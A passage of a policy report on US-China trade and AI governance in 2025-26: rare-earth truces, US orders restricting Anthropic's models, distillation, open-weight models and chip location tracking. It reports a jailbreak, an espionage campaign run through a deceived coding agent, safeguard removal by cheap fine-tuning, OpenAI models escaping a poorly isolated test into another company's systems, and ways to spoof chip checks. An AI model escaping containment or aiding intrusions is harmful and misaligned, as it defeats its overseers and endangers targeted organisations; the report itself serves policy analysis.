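| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 November 2026 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | Not suspended | In force |

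The White House's fact sheet on the deal, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), lists many other commitments by both sides, but none on AI. The United States cut its fentanyl-related tariffs by 10 percentage points and suspended its port fees for a year. China promised to suspend its retaliatory tariffs, let Nexperia's Chinese plants resume trade, drop investigations of American chip companies and buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year.

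The fact sheet also said that China would issue general licences for rare earths and other minerals, which it called the "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023. That was too optimistic, since exporters still need case-by-case licences for the seven elements controlled in April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Both governments called the deal a success, but they did not publicly agree on how much China had given up.

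### Minerals at the 2026 summits

The presidents met three times in 2026 before the end of November but did not settle the mineral dispute. After the Beijing summit in May, the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that China would "address" American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about restrictions on processing equipment. China did not mention a rare-earth deal in its follow-up statements, according to S&P Global (2026), and neither government extended the truce. Harding (2026), in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, lists GE Aerospace and Coherent, which makes lasers and optical parts, among the American companies that could not get rare earths.

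The September summit in Washington extended the truce by only two months. According to the American account, the two sides would keep working towards "appropriate" levels of mineral shipments. Bonnie Glaser, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Trump-Xi Summit Scorecard*, points out that the Chinese account again left minerals out, and cites a Financial Times report that China was meeting only two-thirds of its supply commitments. Without a published figure for "appropriate", outsiders can't check whether China is keeping its word, and the two governments can disagree about it indefinitely. An AI agreement worded this loosely would have the same problem.

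Both governments put the extension into effect in November. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that China's ministry gave no details beyond the new date. China kept its ban on sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced no new agreement on rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

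The new Board of Trade is unlikely to fill the gap, because its remit covers only "non-sensitive goods". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the board held its first meeting by video on 13 November. An adviser told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

### Did mutual leverage make the talks possible?

The case for mutual leverage is that each government could now hurt the other badly enough to make restraint worthwhile. China got the United States to suspend an export control that American officials had defended as a security measure, which years of Chinese complaints had rarely achieved. Bloomberg's *Trump Touts Rare-Earth Win in Talks Showing Xi's Strong Hand* (2025) judged that Trump conceded at least as much as he gained. The United States got China to suspend rules that could have disrupted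 manufacturing worldwide.

The truce then lasted long enough for regular meetings. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, University of Memphis sociologist Junmin Wang argued after the May summit that the new trade and investment boards could prevent "surprise attacks" even if they did not create trust. At their September summit, the presidents extended the truce and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

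The sequence of events supports this argument less than the outcome does. Trump and Xi had agreed to meet in South Korea before either side made its autumn moves, which nearly led to the meeting being cancelled. The two governments had also held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, almost a year before the rare-earth licences. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society offers another explanation for China's interest in AI safety in 2026. She attributes the momentum before the Beijing summit at least partly to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, which made Chinese officials worry that American companies could build powerful cyber tools and keep China from using them.

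Mutual leverage probably helped sustain the truce, and a renewed trade war would have made any meeting between the presidents harder to arrange. But in October 2025 each side mostly got relief from rules the other had announced within the previous five weeks. The truce restored much of the position of early September and added neither limits on AI nor safety measures. It also did not stop new controls. BIS released its remote-access rule for AI chips days before the Shenzhen summit, which went ahead anyway.

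### Security rules as trade goods

BIS had presented the affiliates rule as closing a loophole through which dangerous buyers could get American technology. It reopened that loophole by suspending the rule from 10 November 2025, in return for minerals and other trade concessions. When BIS extended the suspension a year later, it gave no security reason and put off considering public comments on the rule until some future rulemaking. China likewise justified its October controls by the military uses of rare earths, then suspended them for buyers everywhere.

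Under the truce, the United States kept its main chip controls, and China kept its April licensing requirements and its ban on military sales. The rules they suspended were new, and many of China's had not yet taken effect. A government that can win concessions by withdrawing a month-old rule has a reason to issue new rules before every summit. Doing so would add to the loss of credibility that CSIS warned about, including for controls meant to keep dangerous AI from those who would misuse it.

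Both countries have also worked to make themselves harder to threaten. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company plans a second magnet factory for 2028. By spring 2026 the State Department had signed 27 minerals agreements with other countries, according to E&E News' *Trump admin touts 27 mineral deals in bid to counter China*. Lee describes Chinese security officials who will accept American AI chips only as a stopgap until Chinese ones can replace them, which helps explain Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200.

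Both efforts predate the rare-earth shock. American governments had worried about Chinese minerals since at least 2010, and China's chip programme is older than the chip controls. But the shock gave the American effort money and urgency that it had lacked. Progress is slow, and CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* predicts that China will keep its leverage until other supply chains exist. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, says the United States cannot end its dependence quickly or painlessly. In the DigiChina forum, he called "escalate to de-escalate" a dead end that harms companies and allies without giving either government stable leverage.

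The two-month extensions fit Triolo's view. Each government can still do the other serious harm, yet neither has used that power to get a lasting settlement, even on the minerals. If both succeed in replacing the other's supplies, they will lose one of their main reasons for renewing the truce.

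## US orders restricting Anthropic and its models in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice restricted an American AI developer, Anthropic, under laws written mainly to address foreign threats. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused, on safety grounds, to let the armed forces use its model, Claude, for every lawful purpose. In June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use the company's two most advanced models, because officials doubted that its safeguards were strong enough. Both orders affect how far other governments can rely on American AI, although neither directly targeted China.

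### The dispute over military use of Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In January 2026 the Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had previously accepted these limits, giving Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

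That autumn the Pentagon asked for new terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it disagreed.

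The Pentagon held that the law and elected leaders decide what the armed forces may do, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, pointed to two incidents. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news blog's report on a later ruling, links this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Still, an officer planning an operation has reason to worry that even a well-meaning supplier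 might object halfway through.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or compel it under the Defense Production Act, the law behind the priority orders for vaccines. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes.

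### Two statutes, two definitions of risk

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. Pentagon instructions from 2012 describe the adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures would not work, and explain this to Congress.

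The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its broader definition covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Companies can challenge a designation under the statute only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

The government had used the 2018 Act before, against a foreign supplier. Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the Director of National Intelligence barred US intelligence agencies from buying products from Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, and told them to remove any they had. That order used a different part of the Act from the one Hegseth cited. Congress had banned purchases from Huawei, the best-known excluded supplier, by name. As of September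 2026, Anthropic was the only American company to have been designated a supply-chain risk, according to the court case database entry *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

### What the courts decided

Because of the two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Statute | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in San Francisco | Section 3252 | Blocks the designation and both February directives for the time being |
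| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 | Leaves the designation in force but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | District court in San Francisco | Section 3252 | Sets the designation aside and permanently forbids agencies to carry out the directives |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 | Upholds the designation by two votes to one |

The March and April decisions were provisional. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin thought Anthropic was likely to win. The D.C. Circuit put off the legal questions and weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of having judges manage the supply of AI to the armed forces during a war. That quotation appears in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the April order "a resounding victory for military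 readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, although the court had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful.

By August the government had changed its argument. Michael's original four-page memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic then gave uncontradicted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's lawyers argued instead that updates were a risk, because Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and could, in theory, hide something harmful in one.

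Lin found that this risk exists with any AI supplier, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in having publicly disagreed with the government, which is not sabotage. She also found procedural failures. The Pentagon could not show that it had considered less intrusive measures. The regulations require the risk assessment to come from the intelligence under secretary, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but said the Pentagon remained free to choose another AI supplier.

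The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the argument about updates. By Bot Mutiny's account, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in training, and the Pentagon cannot avoid new versions by using an old one forever. The majority therefore did not need to find bad intent, and said it did not doubt that the company's intentions were good. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" appears in a list with words like "sabotage", she read it to mean deception and subversion, which would not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

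The rulings can both be right about what the two statutes mean, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But they conflict over why the government acted. Lin relied heavily on Hegseth's public attack on Anthropic's "arrogance" and on the government's continued work with the company. The D.C. Circuit saw the government as a buyer that could not get the terms it wanted. The Pentagon's concern about updates is real, since nobody can yet inspect a model thoroughly enough to rule out hidden behaviour. But that concern is a better reason to test every supplier's models carefully than to exclude one supplier that had stated its limits openly.

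In late November one designation was void and the other was in force. Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thought it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was still open in October.

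### What the designation means for safety limits

In practice, the section 3252 designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026) reports that government lawyers conceded in court that military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. The lawyers also conceded that contractors could use it under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. Even so, Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if they came back into force.

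Other developers could see the consequences of refusing. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* quoted a source in the contracting industry who told the news site Nextgov/FCW in April that companies feared the government would judge them by their public stances as well as their work. Michael said the Pentagon would "never again" depend on a single AI model. Having several suppliers makes sense for a military, but it also means that no single developer can gain much by withholding its model.

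The dispute shows that the administration was unwilling to give up lawful military uses of AI for a safety reason alone, and a negotiator from another country would notice that. The United States might still accept some outside limits on military AI. A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind China and Russia too, whereas Anthropic's contract bound only the Pentagon, so a government could reasonably accept the treaty and refuse the contract's limits.

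The case may also make American warnings about foreign suppliers less persuasive. European governments had to decide how much of the argument against Huawei was about security and how much was about trade. Now one American court has found that the Pentagon used a security label to punish a critic, while another has ruled that the label was lawful. A government reluctant to act on the next warning can cite the first court's finding.

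### The letter of 12 June

By June, Anthropic had released two versions of its most advanced model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against misuse, including cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted, and only a limited group could use it. On 12 June, the company received a letter telling it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

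Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the US order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The order followed the logic of deemed exports, so it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 help find flaws in software. The company had seen a demonstration and considered it minor. It said the flaws were few, simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that before the launch, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked the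 safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

The government did not publish its side, but there is a reasonable case for acting quickly. Only safeguards separated the public version from the restricted one, so a good enough jailbreak would have given anyone something close to Mythos. Anthropic itself expected someone to find one eventually. In September 2025, it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had persuaded its coding agent that an espionage campaign was defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, and that a few of the break-ins succeeded. An official who remembered that campaign might not have wanted to wait for a full technical review.

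The order did not fit the danger. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, who could still use Fable 5 under the letter, and most foreign users were ordinary customers. The mismatch probably arose because the government used export controls, which let the Commerce Department act within hours but only against foreigners. No American statute gave the department a clear power to recall an unsafe model from everyone.

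Anthropic complied but said it disagreed. It wrote that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about what evidence the state needs to stop a release and who gets to examine it.

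### Eighteen days

Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice. The letter did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Greenberg Traurig explains that telling users apart is hard because many people use Claude only through a sales or coding tool that passes their requests to the model in the background, and the developer may know only which company pays the bill. If that company employs a foreign engineer in Texas, a request from that engineer could be an illegal export. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

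On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a group of trusted partners, and on 30 June it withdrew the directive. Mythos 5 had been a restricted release before the letter, and the end of the licence requirement did not oblige Anthropic to offer it more widely. The company's own terms also kept out Chinese customers. Since September 2025 they had excluded any company more than half owned by organisations from countries that Anthropic does not serve, which include China. BIS adopted a similar ownership test in its affiliates rule later that month.

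The government had tried once before to control AI models. In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule on model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

| | Weights rule, January 2025 | Letter, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Sending abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Any use of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 by a foreign national |
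| Use over the internet | Not covered | Covered |
| Allies | Exception for companies based in 18 partner countries | No exception for the first two weeks |
| Notice | Published, with 120 days to comply | None |
| How it ended | Dropped before it took practical effect | Withdrawn after 18 days |

The 2025 rule was mainly meant to keep model weights from rivals, because anyone who has the weights can run the model privately, remove its safeguards and keep it forever. A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the weights, and the developer can watch for misuse and close the account. The 2026 letter treated both kinds of access alike. The 2025 rule had serious critics, including allies that were not among the 18, but foreign governments could read it and work out how it applied to them.

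### Allied testing and cyber defence

The letter affected joint testing with Britain more directly than any other form of safety cooperation. The British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The letter barred the institute's foreign staff from using the model without a licence, so they could not have checked whether the jailbreak was serious or whether a fix worked. The same applied to foreign safety researchers at Anthropic. The exemption for trusted partners came two weeks later, when the dispute was nearly over.

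The testing relationship survived. On 23 July the British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, which also included results for the leading closed models with the safeguards switched off. They would hardly have done this together if the June episode had destroyed trust between their governments. But the two institutes have a close relationship that goes back years, and a newer partner might have lost more trust after being cut off.

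Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, see a lesson for Britain too, writing that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The loss matters because the models are becoming useful in attack and defence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, at about £65 an attempt. Eighteen months earlier, the best models at the time had made almost no progress. If defenders come to rely on similar models to find flaws before attackers do, a letter from the US government could cut off their access overnight.

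The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic partly because a supplier might deny it the use of Claude. Foreign governments had just as much reason to worry about losing access, and they did lose it because of orders from the US government.

Few countries can solve this by building their own models. Woodward and Rogoyski say the cost of training the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They recommend a mixture of measures, such as running models on domestic hardware, keeping open-weight models in reserve, sharing computing power with neighbours and negotiating guarantees of access. A guarantee would help cooperation if it also set out what happens when one government finds a serious flaw in a model that the other depends on. Woodward and Rogoyski add that most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, so losing a frontier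 model for 18 days is more of a warning than a disaster.

The letter was poorly designed to produce better safeguards or a joint standard because it named neither a test that Fable 5 had failed nor a level of jailbreak resistance that would have satisfied the government. A developer that wanted to avoid a similar letter could not know how strong its safeguards had to be, and an allied institute could not run the same test and compare results. The episode did give developers a reason to make their models safer by taking jailbreak reports more seriously. It also gave them a reason to find out which of their users are foreign, though this doesn't make a model safer.

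Rules about foreign users also do not cover risks that arise inside the developer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test OpenAI thought was isolated, had got out and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off the safeguards and isolated the test badly. Licensing foreign customers could not have prevented the accident, but a common standard for containing such tests would have helped.

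### China, Mythos and distillation

Anthropic briefed senior American officials before starting its April 2026 programme, in which selected organisations used the first Mythos model to repair software. It later gave government partners access, but Chinese organisations got none. News reports cited in Lin's ruling said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use the model, although the Pentagon's designation under section 4713 was in force at the time.

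There is a clear case for excluding them, because a tool that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and a Chinese state-sponsored group had already misused Claude. China does benefit a little from the programme, since repaired browsers and operating systems are safer for Chinese users too. But the programme doesn't help with software made and used mainly in China, and Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Americans might know of flaws in it that nobody had told China about. That fear seems to have made Beijing more interested in talking about AI. It also gave Chinese developers another reason to build their own equivalent.

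American companies accuse Chinese ones of using distillation as a shortcut to such models. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Chinese officials had already told American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026).

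Developers everywhere use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and it is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. It is unclear how much distillation has helped China. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people who know the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

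Distillation is a safety concern because it can copy a model's abilities without the monitoring and filters that surround them. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot, which made Kimi K3, is one of the six companies the agencies named, though the test cannot show whether distillation was the cause. To stop distillation, American developers have to check identities and block users who send large numbers of systematic questions. These measures could also block Chinese researchers testing American models for dangerous behaviour, because their activity would look much the same.

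### Do restrictions push users towards open-weight models?

A government can order a company to switch off a closed model, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access can therefore move risk to where nobody monitors it. When people lose a legal and monitored service, some of them find an unapproved one, turn to a provider outside Western rules or run an open-weight model on their own computers. Gomes argues against restriction "without governed alternatives", such as subsidised access through a monitored cloud service, not against all restriction.

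Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, about two weeks after Washington withdrew its letter, and promised to release the full weights by the end of the month. A foreign company that had just lost access to Fable 5 without notice might want a model that no government can switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as a hedge, though they warn that relying on them carries more political risk than people assume.

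But Gomes's evidence is indirect. It includes a smuggling network that handled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people get round rules, but not how many users switch to open-weight models when a government restricts a closed one. Moonshot would have released Kimi K3 even without the June letter, since a model of that size takes far longer than a month to build.

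Supporters of restrictions can also answer that the substitutes are weaker where it matters most. In a test with 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, running its own code on the target. The best closed models did so in about 20 cases on average. On the simulated company network, the strongest closed models completed the whole attack in six or seven attempts out of ten, compared with Kimi K3's one. An attacker who has to use the open model therefore loses considerable capability, but so does a defender. The closed models' lead may not last, since Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall on the browser test, up from 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model.

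Gomes replies that closed models are not safe either, and some evidence supports this. Researchers removed the safeguards from both an open-weight model and an older OpenAI model by retraining them on as few as ten examples. Retraining the OpenAI model cost less than 20 cents. But the company behind a closed model can refuse to offer retraining, monitor how customers use the model and cut them off. Anthropic discovered the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 because the attackers were running it on Anthropic's service. If they had used a downloaded model, no AI company would have been able to notice.

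## Chip access and chip tracking as a basis for agreements

The letter of June 2026 cut off foreign users of two AI models without setting out how they could regain access. By contrast, the United States has sometimes offered chips to countries and companies that accept conditions. Some researchers propose a treaty based on that exchange, under which a government could buy advanced chips if it let inspectors check how its companies used them.

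### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious American attempt to use chip access as a basis for agreements was the AI Diffusion Rule, which lasted four months. The Biden administration announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
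| Middle group | Most of the world, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Capped for each country |
| Embargoed countries | China, Russia and about 20 others | In practice, none |

The cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million in total processing performance (TPP), the chip controls' measure of speed, for 2025 to 2027 combined. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the cap equalled about 50,000 H100s. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI put twice that many in one data centre in Memphis.

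A country could get more chips in several ways:

- Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per company per year did not count towards the cap.
- A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington that covered export controls and technology security.
- A company from a close partner could build in the middle group outside the caps if its data centres met American security standards. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in partner countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one country in the middle group.
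- A company from the middle group that met the same standards could install the equivalent of up to 320,000 H100s in a country.

The standards covered cybersecurity, guards and locks, staff vetting and dependence on Chinese suppliers. The same rule introduced the short-lived control on model weights.

The rule treated only 10 of the EU's 27 members as close partners. Poland, Portugal and Greece were not among them, although all three belong to NATO. On the day the rule was announced, two European commissioners protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Microsoft warned that countries in the second tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration agreed with much of this criticism. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule, partly because the rule had damaged relations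 with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

Because the rule's terms were public, any government could work out how to get more chips. But the top group was a list of named countries, with no standard that others could meet to join, and this caused much of the offence. A future agreement could keep the security standards and drop the ranking of countries.

### Gulf deals and Pax Silica

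No general rule replaced the Diffusion Rule. Older licence requirements still covered the Gulf states, and the administration negotiated with them one at a time. That same week President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, where the two governments announced an AI data centre campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts. Reuters reported that a preliminary deal would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed 50,000 H100s over three years.

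The UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the first big sales to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

Chip access had already changed G42's behaviour. The company agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. This fits the prediction that leverage works better on countries that want to join the American supply chain than on a rival trying to leave it.

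In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that coordinates the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished chips. The first members included Japan, South Korea and Britain, and the UAE joined within weeks. In June 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reported on new initiatives. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration. It sets up five working groups to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026). *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) questions how Washington will finance and monitor a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama.

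### Security conditions without safety conditions

None of the published terms of these arrangements made access to chips conditional on AI safety. A data centre could meet every standard in the Diffusion Rule even if its customers trained models that nobody had tested for dangerous abilities. In the Diffusion Rule and the Gulf deals, "security" mostly meant keeping chips and models away from China, which makes this gap easy to miss.

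Protection against theft has some safety value, since a thief can run a stolen model without its safeguards. But it deals only with outsiders, so it would not have prevented OpenAI's July 2026 accident, when the company's own models got out of a badly isolated test.

Buyers might well have accepted safety conditions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, G42 joined American developers in promising to publish a plan for managing severe risks from its models, and it published one in February 2025. It received no chips in return. The Commerce Department could have written that promise into G42's licence in November 2025 with little added burden on either side, so the absence of safety conditions seems to reflect American priorities more than Gulf resistance.

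### Finding a chip from the delay in its reply

Conditions on chips mean little if the buyer can quietly send them elsewhere. One way to check a chip's location uses the time it takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

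A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. It has to travel out and back, so the chip can be no farther away than half the distance the signal could have covered:

*Maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in a data centre across the border in Malaysia. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds over fibre, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. China's Hainan island is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. A cautious inspector would base the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, in case a smuggler had a radio link faster than fibre.

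| Reply time | Farthest the chip can be, by fibre | Farthest it can be, at the speed of light | Could it be in Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | No |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | No |
| 16 ms | 1,600 km | 2,400 km | Only with a link faster than fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

The check can show that a chip is outside China but cannot prove that it is inside, because busy networks and indirect cables add delay. A 30-millisecond reply might come from Hainan or from a slow connection in Malaysia. The landmark server also has to be close to the chip. Parts of northern Vietnam are less than 150 kilometres from China, so a data centre there would have to answer a nearby server within about a millisecond to show that its chips are not in China.

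The method relies on the secret key staying in the chip. Someone who extracted the key could answer the location check from a small computer in Malaysia while the chip ran in China. A chip that doesn't respond may be stolen, broken or switched off. Most importantly for an agreement on AI, the check shows where a chip is but not who is using it or for what. If Megaspeed's chips stayed in Southeast Asia, a location check would have found nothing wrong.

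Nvidia already has a tool for this kind of tracking, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as an option for customers who wanted to monitor their chips. A year later, it made the tool compulsory for foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026). The tool will verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia announced the change days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about export controls.

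### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require such checks for exports of advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

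The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes to or moves within a foreign country. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, make it possible to verify whether someone has diverted the chip. An earlier text from August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025) was stricter because it required every mechanism to permit location verification.

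The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists methods Commerce could choose from: periodic audits at the buyer's site, certificates from American companies that keep control of the chips, and the signal check through a landmark server. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that the audits must be periodic but need not be unannounced, so a buyer could move evidence away before the auditors arrived. Nuclear inspectors can make some visits at short notice for this reason.

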